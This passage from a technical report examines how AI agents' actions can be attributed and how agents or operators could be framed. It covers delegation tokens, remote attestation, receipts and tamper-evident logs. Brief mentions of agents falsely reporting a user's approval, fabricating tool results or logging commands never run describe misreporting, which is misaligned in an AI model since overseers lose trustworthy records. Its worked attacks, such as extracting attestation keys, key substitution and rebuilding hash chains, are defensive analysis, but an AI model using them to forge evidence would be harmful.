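*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding such records to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons. The design has a token that identifies the user, one that describes the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and sets out what the agent may do. A service can then check the agent's identity and permission together. AIMS similarly uses an OAuth access token with one field for the agent and another for the user.

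Whether someone can frame a user depends partly on who signs the permission. In ordinary OAuth, an authorization server asks the user to approve and then issues the token. A dishonest operator, or an intruder who controls the server, could issue a token for a user who never approved anything. If the user instead signs the permission with a key that nobody else holds, neither of them can forge it.

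Attribution is harder when the chain of delegation is longer. Suppose Ana lets her assistant spend up to £500 on a boiler repair. The assistant passes the job to a repair firm's agent with a limit of £200 for parts, and that agent orders a part for £450. If each party has signed the permission it passed on, the parts shop can see that the repair firm's agent exceeded its limit and refuse the order. If the shop accepts anyway, an investigator can still see which agent exceeded its limit. But if the repair firm's agent forwards the assistant's token, the shop sees a £500 limit and Ana's name, so the order looks like something her assistant was allowed to do.

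Kasselman and colleagues advise against letting tools forward tokens, mainly because forwarding makes theft easier. They recommend transaction tokens for passing a request between a service's internal programs. These tokens fix details such as the amount, so a program that gets hold of one can't reuse it for a larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues also say that a click on the agent's own confirmation screen isn't enough for authorization without a matching approval at the authorization server. This protects Ana from a faulty or dishonest assistant that reports a click she never made.

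Even then, a signed permission may be much broader than Ana intended. People usually give agents tasks in ordinary language, and something has to turn "get the boiler fixed" into a list of permissions. That step is outside AIMS's scope. If the resulting permission covers all household purchases, the record will show that she authorised a purchase she would have refused.

### Working systems and drafts

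SPIFFE and OAuth are widely used, but the agent-specific work is less advanced. In June 2026, every document in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* was still a draft, as API Evangelist notes. The working group has since adopted the AIMS draft from Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Sharif's framework is one person's submission and does not define a protocol. Web Bot Auth's main specification was due on 30 April 2026, but the group's version was still a draft in September. It grew out of Meunier and Major's August submission, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

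IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of the thinking behind AIMS, attributes the delay to "an assembly gap", meaning that the necessary standards exist but still need to be combined. Otsuka and colleagues think the gaps are structural and that engineering alone won't close them. The assembly argument is convincing for a single agent acting for a single user, where OAuth and SPIFFE already provide most of what is needed. It is less convincing for Ana's boiler, because Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a delegation chain with several links, and a problem statement submitted to the IETF on delegation between organisations lists requirements but offers no solution.

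### Remote attestation

So far the issuer has had to judge for itself whether copy 17 runs the right software. Remote attestation replaces some of that judgment with evidence from the hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that a processor is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing. The process has five steps:

1. The processor loads the agent's harness into the protected area and computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
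2. The harness generates a key pair there and keeps the private key inside.
3. The verifier, which could be the issuer or the marketplace, sends a random number so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, the agent's public key (or a hash of it) and the random number. It uses an attestation key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
5. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the hash of the approved harness.

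If everything matches and the hardware worked as designed, the verifier can conclude that this code held this key. It can then use the public key to check the agent's orders.

In the earlier example, a hosting company's employee used a customer's key to sign a malicious package. If the key never leaves the attested harness, the employee can't use another program to sign with it. But the employee might still be able to give the harness a task that leads it to upload the same package. The attestation and signature would then both be genuine, even though the customer was innocent.

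Attestation doesn't show whether an agent's instructions were legitimate, because the processor measures the code at the start, while the agent's behaviour depends heavily on text that arrives later. An operator could include its standing instructions in the measurement, but not the web pages and messages that the agent will read next week. Attestation may not cover the model either. Many harnesses send text to a model on another company's servers, and attesting the harness doesn't reveal which weights produced the reply. As Ramil and colleagues point out, SPIFFE identifies the running machine or container, not the model.

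AIMS allows hardware evidence but doesn't require it. Drafts that other contributors have submitted to the WIMSE group would put attestation evidence inside workload credentials, so a marketplace could examine it without relying on the issuer's summary.

### Physical attacks on attestation

In 2025, three research teams each showed that someone with physical access to a server could cheaply defeat this protection by placing a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory.

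*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes a device, built for about $50, that behaves normally while the machine starts up and runs its checks, and then redirects some memory addresses. With it, the researchers could read and change protected memory on servers using Intel's SGX, and undermine attestation on servers using AMD's SEV-SNP.

*WireTap*, by Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025), used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract an SGX attestation key. The processor encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. By watching these values as the chip signed something, the researchers could recognise which numbers it was using.

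A single leaked number is enough because of how ECDSA, the signature scheme involved, works. To sign a hash *h* with private key *d*, the chip picks a secret number *k*, derives another number *r* from it, and computes

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*,

keeping only remainders after division by a fixed number *n*. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, which anyone can see. An attacker who learns *k* can rearrange the equation:

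*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*.

With toy values *n* = 11, *d* = 3, *k* = 2, *r* = 5 and *h* = 4, the chip computes 4 + 5 × 3 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11, and then divides 8 by 2 to get *s* = 4. The attacker computes 4 × 2 − 4 = 4 and needs the number that, when multiplied by 5, leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 11. That number is 3, the private key, because 5 × 3 = 15 leaves a remainder of 4.

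Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *TEE.fail*, extended this to newer servers with DDR5 memory, again for under $1,000. They extracted Intel attestation keys and used them to forge statements that passed verification as coming from fully updated machines. They also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's protected AI processors, which depends on the security of the host machine.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim these products prevent physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. That position is reasonable if the machines are in a well-guarded data centre and the customer trusts the people who run it. It is less reassuring if the hosting company may be the impostor or the operator wants to fake a clean record.

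An impostor may not need access to the accused's machines. The manufacturer's certificate shows that a statement came from a genuine chip, but a verifier that doesn't check whose chip it is will accept a statement from any genuine one. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key, and forge a statement that the accused's publicly available harness holds a key of the attacker's choosing. A marketplace that checked only the measurement would accept the attacker's orders as the accused's. Operators can defend against this by enrolling their specific machines, so that verifiers reject statements from any other chip. The attacker would then have to gain access to one of the enrolled servers.

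### Privacy and the power of issuers

If every agent must identify the person behind it, every service it visits learns something about that person. An agent that books medical appointments, compares loans and reads political news would leave a signed trail linking these activities. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, which describes China's planned agent-identity layer, observes that vendors of identity systems increasingly treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, and that platforms have a history of exploiting the identities they collect.

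Issuers gain power too. An issuer can refuse to renew a credential, which would shut an agent out of any service that requires one. It can also frame its own customers by signing a credential that pairs "purchaser-17" with a key the issuer controls. The credential would look valid to the marketplace. Copy 17's operator could deny ever using that key, but would need a public record of issued credentials to support the denial.

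China's system addresses the privacy objection by dividing the knowledge of who is behind an agent between two agencies, which the paper calls split-knowledge binding. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity, including their face, and gives the State Information Center a reference number without the name. The center links that number to the agent's public key and issues a credential. When the agent contacts a service that requires a credential, it proves that a verified person is behind it without revealing who. To identify the person, a legal authority must make the center hand over the reference number and then make the ministry look it up.

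The reply works best against businesses and against a leak at either agency, but it doesn't address a state that can compel both agencies. The paper concedes that no technical control would block an improper request and that the person is not notified. It also accepts that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better. The center can still link all of one person's agents to each other, though not to a name, and each service can follow an agent's visits over time. Several of the paper's contributors work for bodies that help run the system. The paper predates the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no results from real use.

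The paper's claimed protection against framing depends mainly on the registration step. Signed actions add to it, because an attacker can't produce the agent's signature without its key. But the threat model excludes compromised devices and stolen keys, which are obvious ways to frame someone. The system includes measures to stop an attacker from substituting a different agent's key during registration, but the paper says only that they make this attack harder.

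If an agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of a task and they use its key, the records can't show which of them acted. A genuine registration can also lead to the wrong person if someone pays or coerces another person to register an agent for them. The paper calls the person who registers the agent a straw principal and predicts a black market in such registrations, as has happened with other real-name systems. Checking each person's identity only once, and not for each new agent, makes these registrations easier.

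The two-agency trace also depends on Chinese legal process. If an agent with a Chinese credential appeared to break an international agreement, a foreign observer could confirm that a verified person or organisation had registered it, but would have to ask the Chinese authorities which one, even if the suspect was a Chinese state body. The paper predicts that countries with strong legal safeguards will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that agent commerce will split along that line.

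## Signed records of single actions and who signs them

A credential ties a key to an agent, but an accusation usually concerns a single action. To judge the accusation, an observer needs a signed record of that action, also called a receipt. If the signature doesn't cover all the circumstances of the action, an accuser can change the ones it leaves out and use the genuine signature to frame the agent that signed.

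Suppose purchaser-17, the agent from the marketplace example, emails a timber supplier: "Please go ahead with the 10 pallets." The supplier has quoted £1,800, and the firm has given the agent permission to spend up to £2,000. Before sending the email, the harness signs a record with these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | False accusation if the signature doesn't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of record | Outgoing email | An accuser presents a signed draft as a real order |
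| Agent identity | purchaser-17 and its public key | An accuser attributes the email to another agent, whose key also fits the signature |
| Arguments | Hash of the subject, text and attachments | An accuser swaps the attached quote for a more expensive one |
| Recipient | The supplier's address | An accuser sends the order to a second supplier, which then complains that the firm backed out |
| Authority | Hash of the £2,000 permission | An accuser produces an older permission for £500 and says the agent overspent |
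| Time | 09:14 on 3 June | An accuser dates the order to after the firm withdrew the permission |
| One-time number | A random value that the agent never reuses | An accuser presents ten copies of the email as ten orders |
| Position in the session | Seventh action | An accuser presents "go ahead" as the reply to a later, larger quote |

Some of these fields are useful only if other parties keep records or check them. The hash can confirm the text of the email only if somebody keeps the email to compare with it. The one-time number exposes a copy only if the supplier keeps track of the numbers it has already seen. The harness sets the time, so the supplier should check it against its own clock.

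A record can also contain fields that its signature doesn't cover. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that makes a receipt whenever it runs a tool, to help catch tool results that a model has fabricated. The sample receipt, for an email search, lists three results and a sender called Alice. But the signature covers only the receipt's number, the tool's name, the hashes of the input and output, and the time, so someone could change "Alice" to "Bob" without invalidating the receipt. To detect the change, a checker would need the raw search results, which would match the output hash but contradict the name.

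Gupta (2025) proposes a similar receipt in *Verifiability-First Agents*, with no field for the agent or the authority the agent relied on. Agents that shared a signing service would be as hard to tell apart as agents that share an API key.

### Sending a signed message to new recipients

Email has had this problem for years. Many mail systems use DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), in which a domain signs its outgoing messages. Receiving services track each signing domain's reputation and use it to decide which messages are spam. The signature covers the content and sometimes the visible "To" line, but not the envelope address that mail servers use for delivery.

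*DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, 2023) describes how spammers reuse an email provider's valid signature. A spammer opens an account with a reputable provider and sends one message to a mailbox the spammer also controls. The spammer then sends the signed copy to thousands or millions of other people. Receiving services eventually lower the provider's reputation, even though it signed the message for only one recipient, and its other customers' mail starts going to spam folders. DKIM's designers had foreseen this attack but considered it hypothetical.

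Adding the envelope address to the signature would expose the extra deliveries. But forwarding also changes the address, so signatures on forwarded mail would fail too, and a receiver couldn't tell from the failure whether a message had been forwarded or re-sent by a spammer. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, a draft standard by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), has each system that passes a message on add its own signature, covering the sender and recipient for that step. A receiver can then check whether the steps connect. A spammer's copy would either have a gap in the chain or include the domain that re-sent it, which could then be held responsible. Agents that pass tasks to each other could use the same method.

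DKIM2 also has signers using one of its signature algorithms input the word "DKIM2" along with the message, so that the signature won't verify in a protocol that uses a different label. Such labels matter when one key has many uses. In *InterSAGE*, the kernel uses the agent's key to answer attestation challenges and to sign session tokens, log entries and usage records. To answer a challenge, it signs a value that someone else chose. Without labels, a dishonest service could send the text of a fake order as its challenge and get back a valid signature on the order.

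### One signature that fits two keys

The usual security requirement for signatures rules out forgery under a given public key, but it doesn't guarantee that a signature verifies under only that key. In a key-substitution attack, someone takes an existing signature and constructs a second public key under which it also verifies.

The toy RSA signature from the registry example shows this. The agent's public key was 33 and 3, and its signature on version 1.0 of a package, which had a hash of 4, was 16. The signature failed for version 1.1, which had a hash of 5. An attacker can subtract 5 from 16 to get 11 and announce a new public key, 11 and 1. A checker using that key raises 16 to the first power, divides by 11 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash of version 1.1, so the old signature appears to approve that version.

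Some software accepts RSA public keys with an exponent of 1, even though they look absurd. Andrew Ayer, who describes this construction in *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt* (2015), notes that the Go programming language's RSA code accepted them and that a more elaborate method produces keys that all RSA software would accept.

A registry that looks up the agent's certified key is safe, because the signature still gives 4 under the key 33 and 3. The attack works on an observer who recognises the accused by the signature and accepts the key from whoever presents the evidence. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer of website certificates, had this flaw in an early version of its protocol. Applicants proved that they controlled a domain by signing a message and publishing only the signature in the domain's records. An attacker could have taken a signature the real owner had left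 there, built a key that made it fit the attacker's own application, and obtained a certificate for the owner's domain. Ayer traced the flaw to the assumption that a signature identifies one key and one message in his report to the IETF, *Signature misuse vulnerability in draft-barnes-acme-04*. Let's Encrypt blocked the attack before browsers trusted its certificates, and later had applicants publish a hash of their public key instead.

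An operator could expose its agents to framing in the same way by publishing their signatures but keeping the messages private. An accuser could take a signature from the operator's website and produce an incriminating message and a key that verifies the signature for that message.

Signers can prevent this attack by including their public key in the signed data. In the toy example, the attacker would have to write the new key, 11, into the message before computing its hash. That changes the hash, perhaps from 5 to 3, and the signature then requires the key 13. Writing 13 into the message changes the hash again. With numbers of realistic size, the attacker has no practical way to make the key and the hash agree. Including only a name such as "purchaser-17" is weaker, because an attacker can put any name in a new message. *Key Substitution in the Symbolic Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols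 (extended version)* (2007) described including the key in the signed data as a simple countermeasure that developers rarely used.

The risk of key substitution also depends on the signature scheme. According to Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019), in *Seems Legit*, RSA and some versions of ECDSA allow it, while Ed25519, a widely used newer scheme, does not. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, found that, among candidates meant to withstand quantum computers, Dilithium prevents the attack but Falcon doesn't. Their general fix adds one hash to the length of each signature.

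Cremers and colleagues also describe an attack on a routing protocol in which a dishonest relay passes off an honest relay's signature as an accomplice's. The traffic then appears to the endpoints to have bypassed the honest relay. In a chain of agents, a guilty agent could disappear from the record in the same way if an accomplice claimed its signature.

### Four choices of signer

Even a complete record can be false if the party that signs it is lying. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* uses HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key, and checking a receipt requires the same key. This works inside one company, where the harness makes the receipts and the model never sees the key. But an outsider who could check the receipts could also forge them. Public-key signatures let outsiders check a record without being able to forge it, so the record's reliability depends on who holds the private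 key.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares several systems that differ in who signs the record of an action. In Agent Passport System, the agent signs. In Pipelock, a separate program that runs beside the agent signs. Another proposal, AgentROA, signs at the gateway where requests leave the operator's network. A gateway with its own key stops a hijacked agent from rewriting the record, but the operator controls the gateway. In Signet, the server that provides a tool also signs its response. In Figuera's own design, only the service that receives the request signs.

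The table assumes that nobody has stolen a key and that observers accept one valid record as proof of the whole exchange.

| Who signs | Who could fabricate a record | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Whoever controls its key, often the operator or a hosting company | The principal, or the receiver if the record includes its reply |
| Operator's gateway | The operator, even if the agent keeps its own key | The agent, its principal or the receiver |
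| Receiver | The receiver | The agent, its operator or its principal |
| Agent and receiver | Neither alone, but both together | The principal or anyone else named in the record |

A gateway may be enough when one organisation runs all the agents and only wants to know what they did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes that case from environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. In the last two cases, other parties have no particular reason to trust an accused operator's record about itself.

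### Receipts signed by the receiver

Figuera's protocol, Sello, is for an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's machines. The owner wants to know what the agent did, without relying on the agent or the company hosting it. Figuera compares the services that an agent contacts to the iPhones that report the location of a lost AirTag. The tag has no internet connection of its own, and only its owner can read the reports.

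When the agent contacts a service, it presents an authorization token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute a different key and divert the receipts. The service then takes these steps:

1. It checks the issuer's signature on the token.
2. It performs the requested action or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with an identifier derived from the token, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the action succeeded, failed or met with a refusal.
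4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt and sends it to a public log, built so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed.

The owner later searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts. A hijacked agent can delete its own records, but it can't remove the receipts from the log, and it can't forge new ones because it doesn't have any service's signing key. If a thief steals a service's key, the owner can rely on the log's timestamps, which the thief can't backdate.

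Receipts take little computing time or storage. On a laptop, Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to check one, and each receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte. He used a simulated log, so these times don't include sending anything over a network.

Anyone can see in the log which service recorded a receipt under which token, but only the owner can read the receipt. The owner could therefore hide incriminating receipts from an outside investigator. Figuera suggests, as a future extension, also encrypting each receipt to a regulator.

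An agent that contacts no participating service leaves no receipts, and its owner can't tell whether it was idle or acting elsewhere. Figuera calls this suppression and considers having selected services send regular signals, so that a missing signal would raise suspicion. The operator could block those signals too, and Figuera leaves the problem unsolved. A service might also collude with the operator to produce false receipts. The owner may notice this if a real action would have involved several services but only one recorded it. This check wouldn't help with purchaser-17's email, which only the supplier's mail service received.

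The third limit is that services have no incentive to take part, and Figuera says none had adopted the protocol in 2026. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, that payment systems could require them before settling, or that customers might pay more for services that provide them. Tying settlement to receipts looks the most promising, because a service would gain something from each one. Without that gain, the service would only be publishing signed evidence that customers could use against it in a dispute.

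### When the receiver is lying

Sello protects the owner from a dishonest agent or operator. Its threat model assumes that attackers don't have the signing keys of legitimate services, and that at least one service the agent contacts is honest. It offers much less protection when the service is the impostor.

Suppose the timber supplier runs a Sello service and has received one email from purchaser-17. It now has the agent's token, the owner's encryption key and its own signing key, which are all it needs to forge a receipt for a second email ordering 1,000 pallets. The forged receipt would pass every check. The agent's own log would not contain the second email, but an observer couldn't tell whether the supplier had invented it or the agent had deleted it from the log.

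The supplier could also issue another receipt for the order it did receive. Sello has owners treat receipts as duplicates if they match in every listed detail, including the time to the nearest second. But the supplier writes the time, so it could enter a different one. An honest supplier can also produce misleading evidence, because the protocol has it check the token without requiring a signature from the agent. If someone else used the token, the receipt would still point to purchaser-17.

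Evidence meant to convict an agent should therefore include something that only the agent could have produced. PeerReview's authenticators serve the same purpose. Purchaser-17's harness would sign the record of the email, with all eight fields, and send it with the message. The supplier's mail service would check it, then sign and return a receipt containing the record, the agent's signature and the outcome. The supplier couldn't invent the order for 1,000 pallets, because it couldn't produce the agent's signature on it. The firm would have trouble denying the order for 10, and the supplier couldn't deny having received it.

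Because the agent signs first, the supplier has a small advantage. It could keep the signed order and never return a receipt, and the firm would then have only its own record that it sent the email. If the supplier signed first, the agent would have the same advantage, because it could read the receipt and then refuse to sign if the contents were incriminating.

Requiring the accused's signature also helps guilty agents, which can refuse to sign anything. A service can limit this by rejecting unsigned requests, so an agent that wants timber delivered has to sign the order. But an agent that breaks into a server bypasses the check, and many services accept requests from anyone who opens an account. If observers had insisted on an agent's signature in the RubyGems case, they could never have blamed anyone for the flood of packages. The registry could still close the accounts based on its own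 logs, since it could reopen them if it was wrong.

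## Tamper-evident logs

A registry that closes accounts based on its own logs could have edited those logs first, and so could an operator that uses its logs to defend an agent. Signing each entry doesn't prevent this, because whoever holds the signing key can delete an entry or sign a replacement. A tamper-evident log links its entries so that a later change shows up when somebody checks. How much the check proves depends on what the checker knew about the log before the change.

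### Hash chains

The simplest log of this kind is the hash chain that PeerReview's nodes use, in which each hash also covers the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record at position *i*, H is the hash function, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose a hosting company runs the agent purchaser-17 and keeps its log. Three entries show that the agent asked for 10 pallets, received a quote of £1,800 and ordered 10 pallets. A toy hash function starts with a hash of 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the entry and keeps the remainder after division by 97. An employee who wants to make it look as if the agent exceeded its £2,000 limit changes the quote to £2,800.

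| Entry | Number in the record | Original hash | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Quote | 1,800, changed to 2,800 | 84 | 17 |
| 3. Order | 10 | 68 | 61 |

If the employee changes only the quote, a checker will calculate a hash of 17 for the second entry, find 84 in the log and see the mismatch. If the employee also replaces 84 with 17, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the hash should now be 61 but is still 68. SHA-256 works the same way but is far stronger than the toy function, which would still give 84 for a false quote of £1,897.

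But the employee can replace 68 with 61 as well, and then every link is correct again. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can rebuild the chain. Cutting off the end is even easier. Without the third entry, the chain ends at 84 and still passes the check. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a paper on screening gene-editing plans, points out that the beginning of any valid chain is itself a valid chain. The employee could use this to remove a final entry in which the agent cancelled a mistaken order.

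Both attacks fail if the checker has already obtained the hash 68 and the number of entries from somewhere the employee can't reach. A saved summary like this is called a checkpoint.

### Keys that the machine erases

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a way to protect old entries on a machine that an attacker later captures. Kelsey summarised the method in an email that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*. The machine tags each record with a keyed hash, or MAC, and then puts the key through a one-way function F to get the next key:

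*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)  and  *k*ᵢ₊₁ = F(*k*ᵢ)

The machine erases each key once it has the next one. A trusted party elsewhere keeps the first key, *k*₁, and can recompute all the others to check the tags. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only *k*₅₀₁. Nobody can run F backwards, so the intruder can't make a valid tag for a false version of entry 200. The intruder can still forge any entry from 501 onwards. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward security.

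It protects purchaser-17 from an outsider who breaks in on Friday and tries to plant evidence in Monday's entries. It does much less against the hosting company, which could have kept a copy of *k*₁. As with HMAC receipts, anyone who can check the entries can also forge them. In the email, Kelsey mentions a later version by Jason Holt that avoids this by using digital signatures, and adds that the method works only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes the entries.

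### Merkle trees

Logs with changing keys allow only sequential checking, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026). That is slow for an investigator who wants to verify one email among a million entries. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, calculates them like this:

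leaf = H(0, record)
node = H(1, left hash, right hash)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a node as a record. Suppose a log has four records with leaf hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The log keeper combines *a* and *b* into *e*, *c* and *d* into *f*, and *e* and *f* into a root hash. A change to any record changes its leaf and every hash above it, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. The log keeper signs the root hash and the number of records, then publishes them as a checkpoint.

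An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. For the third record, the log keeper supplies the record along with the hashes *d* and *e*. The checker hashes the record to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *f*, and combines *e* with *f* to get the root. If the root matches the checkpoint, the record is in the log.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A checker would need all 1,048,575 later entries to check the first entry of an equally long hash chain against its last hash.

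A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with everything in a shorter one. If the example log grows from four records to eight, the log keeper supplies one hash, *g*, that covers the four new records. The checker combines the old root with *g* and compares the result with the new root. If someone had inserted an incriminating record between the second and third, the first half of the tree would no longer produce the old root, and no value of *g* would make the result match the new root. For most other sizes, the proof needs a few more hashes.

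In their 2009 paper *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach proposed that auditors check a log keeper's honesty by demanding both kinds of proof. They reported that their design could record more than 1,750 events a second and answer more than 8,000 audits a second. However, a change to the log will go unnoticed if no auditor asks for proof.

A public log could also expose an issuer that frames its customers with false credentials. If marketplaces accepted only credentials that appeared in the log, purchaser-17's operator could search the log for credentials issued in its name that it never requested.

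### Timestamps and witnesses

An operator that keeps its checkpoints private can replace them along with the log. It can instead send each root to a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the current time. *NovaFabric* attaches such a timestamp to each recorded run. The timestamp proves that the root existed by the time shown, but the authority will stamp any hash it receives. The hosting company could keep one log with the £1,800 quote and another with the £2,800 quote and have both stamped within the same minute. It could then show the honest log to purchaser-17's owner and the false one to an investigator.

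Independent witnesses can prevent a log operator from showing different logs to different readers. A witness co-signs a checkpoint only after receiving a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it signed, and readers reject any checkpoint without enough of these signatures. Certificate Transparency's designers recognised this danger but left the remedy for later. *NovaFabric* uses a witness protocol by Syta and colleagues, and Figuera also has witnesses co-sign the public log that holds Sello's receipts.

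If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* signatures, any two accepted checkpoints must have at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses in common. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three would have to sign both versions of the hosting company's log, so the company couldn't get both accepted with only two dishonest witnesses. If two witnesses were unavailable, though, the log couldn't get enough signatures for new checkpoints.

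*AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording AI decisions, warns that a witness may collude with the log keeper even if a reader accepts that witness as independent. Readers can guard against this by comparing checkpoints with each other.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a public blockchain instead, so that organisations in a dispute don't need to have agreed on a witness beforehand. This is useful when the agents of two strangers deal with each other. A hosting company and its customer can name witnesses in their existing contract.

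The recorder puts one root on the blockchain for each batch of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one entry a second, up to 100 seconds of entries would be unprotected. Batches of 10 would reduce that to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. The estimates combine usage measured on a test network with assumed fees.

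### Planting evidence before and after a checkpoint

Suppose witnesses sign a checkpoint of purchaser-17's log every midnight. On Thursday, a marketplace reports that somebody tried to break into its sellers' accounts on Monday. The hosting company's employee can't now blame purchaser-17 by adding login attempts to Monday's entries, because the altered log wouldn't match Monday night's checkpoint. The employee would have needed to add them on Monday, before the witnesses signed.

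This rules out anyone who looks for a scapegoat after the event. It does not rule out impostors who planned the violation or heard about it before midnight, though more frequent checkpoints would give the latter less time. Planting evidence in advance is also riskier, because the impostor has to commit to a story before knowing what other records will contain.

Whoever controls a log can still write an entry for an action that never happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites a preprint in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 omitted or invented entries. A false entry gets the same checkpoints and witness signatures as the genuine ones, and the accused operator can't remove it without appearing to tamper with the log. A witnessed entry therefore proves that somebody wrote it before the checkpoint, but proving that the action took place requires other evidence.

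### Tests on agent systems

The prototypes of 2026 add little delay. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured 22 microseconds per entry for a hash chain and 0.24 microseconds for adding the same data to a plain list. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) describes PunkGo, which keeps a Merkle log of agents' actions on a personal computer. PunkGo took about 1.3 milliseconds to process an action that changed something. An inclusion proof from a log of 10,000 entries was only 448 bytes, but took 19 milliseconds to produce because the software first loaded every hash in the tree. *NovaFabric*'s overhead was too small to separate from the variation between runs.

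Two related papers tested other kinds of records. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) tested signed human decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) tested a hash chain over successive versions of a model's weights.

| Source | Test | Result | Adversary left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings | All detected | One who recomputes the whole chain |
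| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Edits, deletions, reorderings and forks (second versions of the log), each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries | All detected by the full system | One who controls the machine when it writes an entry |
| Zhang | A change to the third of five records, made directly in the database | The record no longer matched the original root | One with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the tree |
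| *NovaFabric* | A changed field, a removed seal and an altered timestamp | All rejected | A dishonest holder of the signing key |
| Fernandez | Nine types of attack on 200 signed decisions | All detected | One with a stolen key |
| *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* | A small change to the third of ten versions, with all later hashes recomputed | The final hash did not match the genuine one | One who acts before the checker has the genuine final hash |

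The high detection rates mostly confirm that the software applies its hashes and signatures correctly. Bindschaedler and colleagues' test is more informative because they added the protections one at a time. The hash chain alone missed every fork and any edit or deletion of the last entry. Adding Merkle trees caught the changes to the last entry, but the forks were exposed only when the Merkle roots were recorded on the blockchain. Nakrani reports that a hash chain caught every deletion because a deletion breaks the link to the next entry. No entry follows the last one, so the result shouldn't be taken to cover truncation.

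Only the fork test and the test on model weights gave the checker a false log with correctly computed hashes. Both checkers detected the false log because they already had a genuine root or final hash for comparison. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, also needs such a hash. If an administrator rewrites its entire log, only a hash stored elsewhere will reveal the change.

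None of the tests in the table planted an entry that was false when it was logged. PunkGo would be vulnerable to this even with an honest administrator, because the agent runs its own commands and PunkGo records what the agent reports about them. A hijacked agent could report a command it never ran.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires these logs to be kept for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.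 The international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act doesn't require cryptographic protection. An operator could comply with Article 12 by keeping logs in a database that its own staff can edit, but those logs would be weak evidence in a dispute over whether an agent was framed. Many agents, probably including one that buys timber, also fall outside the high-risk categories. Zhang adds that Article 12 assumes a central provider controls the logs, which doesn't fit someone running an agent on a personal computer.

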